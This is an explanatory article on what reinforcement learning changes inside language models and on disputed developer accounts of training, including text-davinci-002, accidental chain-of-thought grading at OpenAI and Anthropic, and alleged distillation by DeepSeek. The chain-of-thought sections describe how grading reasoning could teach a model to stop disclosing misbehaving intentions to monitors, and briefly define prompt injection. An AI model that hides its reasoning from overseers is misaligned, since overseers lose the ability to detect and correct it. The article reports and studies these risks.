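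This view also explains why studies of the same algorithm can reach opposite conclusions. Experiments that train on problems the base model can already solve will tend to show elicitation, while those that use slightly harder problems may show new capabilities. To predict the result for a commercial model, an outsider would need to know which training problems its developer chose and how often the base model solved them.

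### How much still comes from imitation

Some people on AI forums argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitating text, even though RLVR makes an important practical difference. They emphasized that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, while RLVR may give it only one verdict of right or wrong on a solution thousands of tokens long. Models' chains of thought also remain mostly readable, although rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep them that way.

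A hypothetical example shows the proposed difference in scale. Suppose random text would solve a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, imitation raises that rate to one in 1,000, and RLVR raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation contributes about 322 bits and RLVR about 10.

Critics reply that some bits matter far more than others. A small change in how a model chooses its next step could affect every problem it attempts, whereas it can store a huge number of facts that never help it solve one. Readable reasoning is also weak evidence that little has changed, since a mathematician can express a new idea in familiar words. Another reply is that developers devote a substantial share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which suggests they find the return comparable to that from more pretraining.

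The argument is a persuasive reminder of how much RLVR depends on pretraining, but it doesn't establish C. Raising a success rate from one in a billion to 90% takes only about 30 bits, less than a tenth of imitation's share in the example, yet it turns a problem nobody could practically solve with the model into one the model usually solves on the first attempt.

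## What changes inside the model during reasoning training

To find which changes in a model cause its improvement from RLVR, researchers have swapped tokens between a base model and its trained version, tracked the models' internal activity, and counted the weights that training altered. With each method, they found that much of the change is concentrated in a few places. Because a small change can have large effects, this is weaker evidence for the elicitation view than it seems.

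### Borrowing a few tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports the most direct experiment. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without SFT. Average accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. The team then had the base and trained models write solutions together.

1. Both models process the problem and everything written so far.
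2. A program compares the token that each model rates most likely to come next.
3. If the two tokens match, the base model picks the next token by its usual random sampling. If they differ, the program writes the trained model's token.
4. The new token joins the text for both models, and the process repeats until the solution ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.44%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. This share is imprecise because it is based on only 120 problems (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). But the team found similar shares, between 87% and 107%, for three pairs of models on the easier MATH-500 problems.

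One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions form two families, one with 67 pairs and one with 51. One jointly written solution reached 118 by adding these counts. At that point, the base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The program wrote "Wait", and the base model then checked, mostly using its own tokens, whether the families overlap. It found that (0, 0) belongs to both and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model alone never reached 117 in 16 attempts. It did so 10 times with tokens from the trained model, and the trained model did so 15 times.

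A borrowed "Wait" doesn't always help. In one geometry problem, it led the base model to question its assumption that a rhombus's diagonals lie along the axes. The doubt was justified, but the solution still relied on the assumption and reached a wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues had found that a chat model's token is usually the one the base model ranks highest, but they didn't measure how much the exceptions matter. In this experiment, the exceptions have a large effect. When 4% of tokens come from the trained model, a 6,000-token solution contains about 240 of them, and each becomes part of the text that the base model continues. The jointly written solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

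### Why the shares don't add up

All 1,920 jointly written solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. The team therefore tested that word alone by forcing the base model to start with it and giving no further help.

| How the solution was written | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
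| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

The third row controls for the randomness of sampling. Borrowing a token removes that randomness at its position, which could help by itself. Using the base model's own top token also removes it, but this added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, compared with 5.2 points for the trained model's tokens. Most of the benefit after the opening therefore came from which tokens the trained model chose.

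The full procedure's 90.5% includes the opening's 35%, so the two can't be added. Subtracting one from the other leaves 56% of the gain for the later tokens, but this isn't their separate contribution, because the team measured them only after the opening. For example, if an opening alone raised accuracy from 10% to 13%, later tokens alone raised it to 12%, and both together raised it to 19%, the later tokens would add 2 points by themselves and 6 points after the opening, because part of the gain needs both changes.

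The 35% figure is also rough. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs, and forcing the slightly longer opening "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.61%. In 43% of the jointly written solutions, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of starting on the problem. Some of the opening's benefit may therefore come from correcting this mistake, and a better prompt might do the same.

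### Knowing when to check

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Every simple rule the team tried for inserting the word lowered accuracy, which suggests that the word itself is not enough. When they forced "Wait" each time the base model began a heading just after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. A rule like this can interrupt a solution that was going well.

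These failures fit an idea from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025). As *What RL Brings to Reasoning* summarises it, models trained to reason mainly learn when to use behaviours the base model already has.

Timing may not be the whole explanation, however. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its predictions most. Given one position with a large change and one without, the base model is less certain at the first about 95% of the time. But applying power sampling only at such positions didn't improve accuracy, so the base model still lacks a good way to choose what to write there.

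Most of the borrowed tokens also had no obvious connection to reflection. The team examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% of the borrowed tokens were ordinary wording changes, and fewer than 3% were openings or pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait". Many of the wording changes may be harmless, but nobody has tested which kinds of token account for the gain. The team suggests borrowing only the reflective tokens and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

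The experiment doesn't show that the base model could have found the solutions unaided, since the trained model chose the tokens that mattered. Similarly, a weak chess player may win a 50-move game because a grandmaster suggested two moves the player couldn't have found. Better evidence for elicitation is that, with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The two models writing together solved 67.5%, clearly more than the trained model alone, although their lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training therefore seems to remove more variety than the gain in accuracy requires.

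### Format first, then some reasoning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. They trained a single autoencoder on activity pooled from 13 versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, saved over 600 steps of RLVR, so a given feature meant the same thing in every version. When a separate autoencoder is trained for each version, the features don't match.

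Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the layers nearest the output. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Some of the weakened features responded to the objects and units in a problem.

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular tag, so the team graded each solution with and without that requirement. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the tag was required, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when it wasn't. The starting model could often find the answer but lost credit for not putting it inside the tag. In one case, it correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tag.

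Du and colleagues reproduced this effect without training by adding the strengthened features to the starting model's internal activity, which raised strict accuracy to 19.2%. That is slightly more than training achieved, though the confidence interval runs from 13% to 27%. The paper's abstract gives the recovered share of the gain as about 80%, which doesn't match these figures. Features chosen at random didn't produce the same peak, so the format features probably caused the improvement.

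The team also tested whether trained models solve problems that they couldn't solve before. Using a Qwen model built for mathematics, they found 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and that the trained model got right. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Training therefore elicited an ability the base model already had, but the test was unlikely to show anything else, because the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of its attempts on average.

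After 2,000 more training steps on harder problems, however, the first model's accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. Another comparison tested how much of the gain could be achieved without training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained model without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
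| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.6% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 36.0% | 45.2% | 61.4% |

The examples recovered nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but only about a third on MATH-500, so training probably did more on MATH-500 than teach the model how to present an answer. A better prompt might recover more of the gain.

Du and colleagues also identified a set of features that the trained model's arithmetic depends on. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than a point. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. The trained model keeps these features active as it writes, whereas in the base model they fade, and adding them artificially doesn't reproduce the trained model's process.

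The method is likely to underestimate changes in reasoning. The autoencoder misses about half of the variation in the model's activity, and the main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text. The model tracked most closely had been through instruction tuning, so its existing abilities didn't all come from pretraining. The same kinds of format feature grew stronger in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but experiments on their causal role in those models were inconclusive.

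### Features that appeared during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the opposite interpretation. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with RLVR and tracked it with an autoencoder that takes token order into account. They scored each of 24,576 features by how much more active it was on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Thirteen features scored about zero early in training and clearly higher by the end.

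The paper describes four of them. One responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, and another to words that break a problem into parts, such as "identify" and "determine". A third responds to "we can write" before a new equation, and the fourth responds to words for taking action, such as "test" and "using". The team concludes that RLVR created new reasoning behaviours rather than only strengthening old ones.

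The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The team trained the autoencoder only on the final model, so its features might not capture the same behaviour if the base model represents it differently. Du and colleagues' pooled training reduces this problem. The tracking also began at step 2, not with the base model. The final-answer feature looks like the formatting that Du and colleagues observed, and phrases like "we can write" are common in mathematical pretraining text. The team did not report removing the 13 features to see whether accuracy fell.

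Another result in the paper shows that a model can gain many new features without gaining much ability. Training on problems that the starting model had failed eight times out of eight produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems, while training on medium-difficulty problems produced only 4 such features. But the hard problems raised the model's average score over five tests only from 30.9% to 31.9%, while the medium ones raised it to 38.1%. Some of the features specific to hard problems responded to words for logical deduction, and others responded to filler that makes a text look like reasoning.

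Using a broader set of reasoning features to guide training raised the average score to 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. This suggests that some of the features are useful, but the paper elsewhere reports 37.6% for ordinary training, so the benefit may be less than one percentage point.

### Few weights, large effects

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same after the methods the paper groups as reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

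To test whether the changed weights were enough, the team retrained the starting model with all other weights frozen. The resulting model matched or slightly beat the fully trained one on every test, and the two models' weights were almost identical. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, and the changes to each weight matrix had almost full rank, which means they couldn't be reduced to a few simple patterns.

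The share of weights that training changes is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights, but it has 671 billion parameters, so the other 14% is about 94 billion. Changing those was enough to produce its large gain on AIME problems.

The count of unchanged weights also depends on numerical precision. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store weights in a format with only two or three significant digits. Many of the weights counted as unchanged may have received updates that were too small to be stored or to exceed the threshold.

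The low share doesn't seem to be specific to reinforcement learning either. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, and they also found it in SFT on a model's own filtered answers. The KL penalty made little difference. These findings fit the idea that such training adjusts existing behaviour, but they don't rule out new abilities. A model can build those from its own partial successes, as in the arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue.

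Of the studies described here with internal measurements or token swaps, only this one covers preference tuning. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Those shares are close to R1-Zero's, so counting unchanged weights doesn't distinguish training on preferences from training on checkable answers. None of the models in the comparison is a clear case of RLHF in the narrow sense, because the preference-tuned ones were trained without a separate reward model.

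The other experiments rewarded models with at most 8 billion parameters for correct mathematics, so they can't show what RLHF changes. But the token-swapping procedure would work equally well on versions of a model saved before and after RLHF. The programming scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade rose sharply during RLHF, and researchers could use the procedure to test whether most of that gain came from a few tokens that stop the model from repeating itself.

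## Developer statements about training that were wrong or contested

Researchers studying the effects of RLHF need to know which models were trained with it, and usually only the developer can tell them. Developers' statements about training have sometimes been wrong, misleading or impossible to confirm. In 2022, researchers blamed RLHF for the behaviour of an OpenAI model that had not been trained with it. In 2026, OpenAI found that it had been breaking one of its own training rules. Since early 2025, DeepSeek and its American competitors have disagreed about where some of DeepSeek's training data came from.

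### The model that never had RLHF

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT and explained how it had trained it with RLHF. In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had trained the versions available to customers on the same human feedback data, but with a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe in a later publication. Most people who used text-davinci-002, one of those versions, assumed that it was an RLHF model.

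The assumption shaped *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a collection of text-davinci-002's odd behaviours by a researcher who writes as Janus and was then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. When Janus asked the model whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there is no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. If Janus rewrote part of the reply, the model usually returned to the same closing sentence. Making the sampling moderately more random changed little, and making it much more random turned the replies into nonsense.

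The clearest example involved random numbers. When asked for a whole number between 0 and 100, GPT-3's original base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. But text-davinci-002 usually favoured one number strongly, often 97, giving it between about 10% and 70% of the probability, depending on the prompt. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

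The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". RLHF was a plausible explanation because reinforcement learning was already known to make outputs less varied. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody pointed out that the model might not have been trained with RLHF.

Several people then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus changed the post's title, added a correction and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. OpenAI settled the question by publishing an index of its models for researchers. According to the index, the company had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers written by people and model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It had trained a newer model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF.

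The correction left the observations intact. The model really did have a favourite number, but reinforcement learning on text-davinci-002 itself couldn't be the reason.

### Testing the RLHF model

Once text-davinci-003 was available, researchers could check whether a model actually trained with RLHF behaved the same way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post also from Conjecture, compares the two models by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. A model that gives all 101 numbers an equal chance has an entropy of 6.7 bits, while one that gives 70% to a single number and divides the rest equally has 2.9 bits.

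Text-davinci-003 didn't show the strong preference for 97 on Janus's original prompt. Across four prompts, the author found no consistent difference in entropy between the base model and the tuned ones. The suggested explanation is the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually lacks.

The test is weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety. Two of the four prompts imitated a programming session, and Janus had already found that such a prompt made even text-davinci-002 choose numbers fairly evenly. OpenAI's service also returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so the author had to estimate a range for each entropy. The first version of the post used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both tuned models from code-davinci-002. After the author corrected this, the base model no longer had the lowest entropy.

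One commenter rejected the conclusion altogether. In their experience, text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002 and kept rhyming when told not to. The commenter suspected that the entropy of single tokens was the wrong measure. If a model's stories all end with a wedding but reach it by different routes, the next word may be hard to predict at every point even though the ending is always predictable. The author agreed that variety is difficult to measure, and had abandoned an attempt to compare the overall meaning of answers because the method rated similar answers as far apart.

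Better evidence now supports the commenter. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced output variety compared with SFT on the same base models. Janus may therefore have been right that RLHF can cause this kind of behaviour but wrong that text-davinci-002 was an example.

RLHF might also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, SFT on their answers could have passed on their tendencies, just as DeepSeek's R1 inherited solutions that RLVR had made common. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the earlier models.

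The follow-up post calls this unlikely because text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and didn't show the same collapse. But text-davinci-003 is the newer model, so it can't have generated the examples, and the models that did may have behaved differently.

### Whether OpenAI lied

People on AI forums later disagreed about OpenAI's conduct. Some accused the company of lying for about ten months of 2022, or at least of badly misleading everyone. One supported this by asking whether anyone had read the announcement correctly before OpenAI published its index. Others replied that OpenAI had never claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper. They conceded that OpenAI's documentation made it easy to think so, and that the company did little to correct the mistake, although individual employees did correct it.

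The footnote makes a deliberate lie unlikely, since a company trying to hide the difference had no need to mention it. But "slightly different" was a poor description, and one more sentence in January 2022 explaining the difference would have prevented the confusion. Whether the final stage was SFT or reinforcement learning may not matter to a customer who wants a model that follows instructions, but it matters more than anything else about the model to a researcher studying what reinforcement learning does.

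### Chains of thought that OpenAI graded by accident

OpenAI's rule against grading a model's chain of thought is meant to keep the model from learning to hide its reasoning. Much of the company's reinforcement learning uses graders, which are language models that read a record of what the trained model did and help set its reward. To follow the rule, OpenAI has to keep the chain of thought out of what the grader uses.

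In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" at keeping the chain of thought (CoT) out of training. Redwood noted that OpenAI's models were quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave, and it had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to avoid training on the CoT.

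In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought of several released models. *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, from the Mexican news site SDPnoticias, describes three mistakes.

| What the grader was scoring | Models affected | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| How useful the model's work was | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Under 0.6% |
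| How useful the model's work was | GPT-5.4 mini | Under 1.5% |
| Unnecessary requests for confirmation (penalised) | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | No figure given |
| Falling for a prompt injection (penalised) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | Under 0.3% |

A prompt injection is text, for instance on a web page, that tricks a model into following a stranger's instructions. In all three mistakes, the graders were supposed to judge something else but could also see the chain of thought. None of the mistakes was an attempt to control how the models reasoned.

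The published figures don't quite agree. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5%, but SDPnoticias gives 1.5% as the limit for GPT-5.4 mini. Redwood worked from an early draft that OpenAI later revised, so the two may have used different versions, or one may have mixed up the models.

Either share could still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 1.5% of that is 150 billion.

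OpenAI found the problem by building a tool that searches the inputs to its reward calculations for chain-of-thought text and running it on past training. It also corrected the faulty rewards. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. The newsletter Ninzaverse reports that the tool now sends a private warning to the researcher responsible, then posts the case in a channel that the whole company can read.

### What the reviewers could confirm

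According to Ninzaverse, three outside organisations reviewed OpenAI's draft before publication. They were Redwood, Apollo Research and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Only Redwood seems to have published an assessment, so it is hard to know what the other two checked or whether they agreed with OpenAI.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. But its review drew on the draft, conversations with OpenAI staff, and OpenAI's own list of models and shares of affected samples. Redwood therefore checked OpenAI's reasoning more than its records.

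OpenAI offered two main arguments that the mistake had done no harm. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the chain of thought, and the company's measure of how well the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on that measure.

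This evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused Redwood. The remaining concern was about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected samples, and the grader lowered the reward only then, this would happen about 15 times in a million, since 1.5% of samples were affected. (Redwood's post gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error.) In a large enough run, that might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the measure might not change at all. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

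OpenAI also withheld the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood considered this the most important missing fact, because a weak pressure can have a large effect if training is long enough. OpenAI answered the most important of Redwood's other questions by adding information to the post, but Redwood still wrote that the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report.

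Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake by testing the models. OpenAI has released data and code for part of its test suite, which lets other researchers repeat some of the measurements, but doing so would not have revealed the mistake if OpenAI is right that it had no measurable effect. A small amount of grading was also compatible with the models' willingness to write down bad intentions, which Redwood had taken as an encouraging sign.

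### Similar mistakes at Anthropic

Anthropic had already reported a larger error of the same kind. It exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A commenter on Redwood's article quotes Anthropic as saying that the error was confined to office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

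Opus 4.6's training also had a separate fault, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Anthropic noticed this fault first, and Redwood argues that the company should then have changed its procedures enough to prevent the larger error.

Redwood thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error, and the arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance of finding none in a random 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would catch a fault affecting 0.6% of inputs only about 45% of the time, and one affecting 0.01% about 1% of the time. Reading samples would therefore have been a poor way to find most of OpenAI's errors, and an automatic search is much better suited to them.

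OpenAI broke a strict rule of its own, but it is less clear that Anthropic had said anything false. Anthropic's errors mainly show how easily a developer can lose track of what its rewards depend on. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its chain of thought exposed during training, which Redwood attributes to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case for its recent models didn't depend much on the chain of thought.

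### Where DeepSeek's training data came from

DeepSeek credits RLVR with most of R1's reasoning ability, and most of the reasoning examples used for SFT came from DeepSeek's own models. OpenAI suspected that some of the ability came from OpenAI's models instead. Shortly after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI began to raise concerns privately and opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. Bloomberg reported this in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, carried by The Straits Times.

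DeepSeek was accused of using distillation to train R1. If the accusation is true, the company's description of R1 omits an important part of the training. Some of the model's behavior, and perhaps some of its ability, could have come from models trained with RLHF.

When Nature published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper in September 2025, the team wrote that the base model's training data came from the public internet and might include text written by OpenAI's models, but that any such text was there unintentionally, Science News reports. This is believable, because by 2024 the web contained a great deal of text from ChatGPT. But OpenAI's allegation was about setting up accounts to get its models' answers and train on them, which is different from collecting web pages that happen to contain those answers.

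Peer reviewers couldn't decide between the two. They could question DeepSeek's methods and ask for a clearer description, but they couldn't learn from a paper where trillions of tokens of pretraining text came from.

### What the accusers have shown

In February 2026, OpenAI made a more detailed accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", as quoted by Just Security, a law and policy site. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Bloomberg described the memo as being about DeepSeek's efforts to train R1's successor, so even if the accusation is accurate, it may not explain R1 itself.

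Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. This explanation is more useful than a bare accusation, though outsiders can't inspect the records.

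Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies together, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek's share was small, but 150,000 good examples could still make a large difference, since R1's first SFT stage produced a large gain with only a few thousand.

Some of the requests asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria, which Anthropic interprets as using Claude as a reward model. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's grades as rewards for reinforcement learning, in addition to copying its answers. That would make it harder to distinguish distillation from the methods DeepSeek says it used.

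The US government joined the dispute in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused six companies of such campaigns and stated as fact that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train R1 and V3. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

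The agencies have access to intelligence that the public doesn't, so their agreement with the companies is some evidence that the companies are right. But the section on DeepSeek offers no records that outsiders can check, and its details don't fit the original R1 well. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7, came out after R1, and some came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but they describe R1 as the model released in early 2025.

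The list also leaves out o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model when DeepSeek was developing R1. Even if DeepSeek had used o1, it couldn't simply have copied the long solutions that R1 learned to write, because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought. The agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the nine skills they list are mostly kinds of writing, question answering and tool use, and don't include mathematics, where R1-Zero improved most clearly.

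OpenAI reported another campaign on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. In this one, the operators tried to get the models to repeat their hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI saw was in July 2026, a year and a half after R1's release, so the campaign shows that distillation of reasoning is a real concern but does not help explain R1.

By late 2026, there was fairly good evidence that people connected with DeepSeek had collected answers from American models on a large scale. Public evidence did not show whether DeepSeek had deliberately used such answers to train the original R1.

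The dispute matters less for R1-Zero than for R1. Text from OpenAI's models may have made DeepSeek's base model better at mathematics. Science News reports that this base model was already more accurate than GPT-4o on reasoning problems, although a model can learn from a weaker one. But R1-Zero's large gain came later, during training in which DeepSeek says the model learned only from its own solutions. A critic who attributes that gain to distillation would have to argue that DeepSeek misdescribed the RLVR stage too, and none of the published accusations includes that claim.

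### Ambiguity, error and missing evidence

The confusion over text-davinci-002 came from ambiguous wording. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model, and the right employee could have given the correct answer if asked directly. Employees asked about the graded chains of thought, however, would have given honest but wrong answers until somebody searched the training runs, because they presumably believed that the rule was working.

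The dispute over R1 is about whether answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went into its training data. DeepSeek probably knows, but outsiders can't establish this. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish more of their account records, which would help show who asked their models for answers, but only DeepSeek's training data could show whether those answers were used for R1.

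## How a statement about training can be checked

How well outsiders can check a developer's account of training depends mostly on what the developer lets them see. Published documents show what the developer claimed. Model outputs, weights and training records can each show more about whether the claim is true, but fewer people have access to them.

Showing that a developer used a method is also much easier than showing that it didn't. One log of a reward model scoring answers would prove that a model was trained with RLHF. To prove that it wasn't, a developer would have to account for every stage of training, starting from random weights.

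### With documents only

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". Its list of data sources includes information that users and "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The section doesn't name the base model, the order of the training stages or the source of the rewards, and it doesn't mention RLHF. Its description would fit a model rewarded only for correct answers, one rewarded only by a preference model, or one trained with both kinds of reward.

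Such wording is easy to over-read, as researchers did with text-davinci-002. Some common phrases are compatible with several methods.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Trained with reinforcement learning" | Whether the rewards came from people, another model or an automatic check |
| "Trained on human feedback" | Whether the method was RLHF, DPO or imitation of highly rated answers |
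| "Trained without human preference data" | Whether an AI judged the answers, or the model learned from the outputs of an RLHF-trained model |

Other details of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training appear in the evaluation sections, not in the section headed "Model Data and Training". OpenAI explains there that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training, so they don't measure how well the model handles new attacks. It also says that it trained the model to undo its own changes in long tasks without touching the user's work.

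The date of a statement also matters because the developer may revise it. OpenAI published the card on 5 March 2026 and revised the section on the chain of thought on 24 April. The revision notice gives the date but not the earlier wording, so readers need an archived copy to see what changed. The revised section doesn't mention that graders had seen some of the model's chains of thought during training, which OpenAI disclosed in May. OpenAI may not have known this in April, and even careful readers of the card can't catch an error that OpenAI itself has missed.

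### With outputs only

Anyone who can use a model can look for habits that a training method tends to produce, such as flattery or a lack of variety. These habits are poor evidence of which method was used, because different methods can produce the same habit, as with text-davinci-002's tendency to give the same number when asked for a random one.

Statistical tests can answer the narrower question of whether one model was built from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers.

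1. The tester writes random prompts that have no obvious next word.
2. The tester gives them to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
4. If the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control, the test counts it as derived from that parent.

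Suppose the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. The gap of 7 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

On more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test flagged 80% to 90% of all related pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were truly related. The second figure depends on how common related pairs are. If a test flags 85% of related pairs and 1% of unrelated ones, about 90% of the flagged pairs will be related when one pair in ten is related, but fewer than half will be when only one pair in a hundred is.

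Heavy fine-tuning can hide that one model was derived from another, as can a developer who deliberately alters the model's answers. Similar training data can make unrelated models look related. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

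Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A language model predicts text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early on, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. The original developer therefore checks whether the suspect model predicts the later examples better. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show this correlation only by chance, however similar its own data was. The developer can then calculate the exact probability of a false alarm.

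Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a correlation this strong in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less. They also developed two versions of the test for when the tester has only text that the suspect model generated. One needs a few hundred tokens, but the original developer has to repeat the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data. The other needs several hundred thousand tokens but no retraining.

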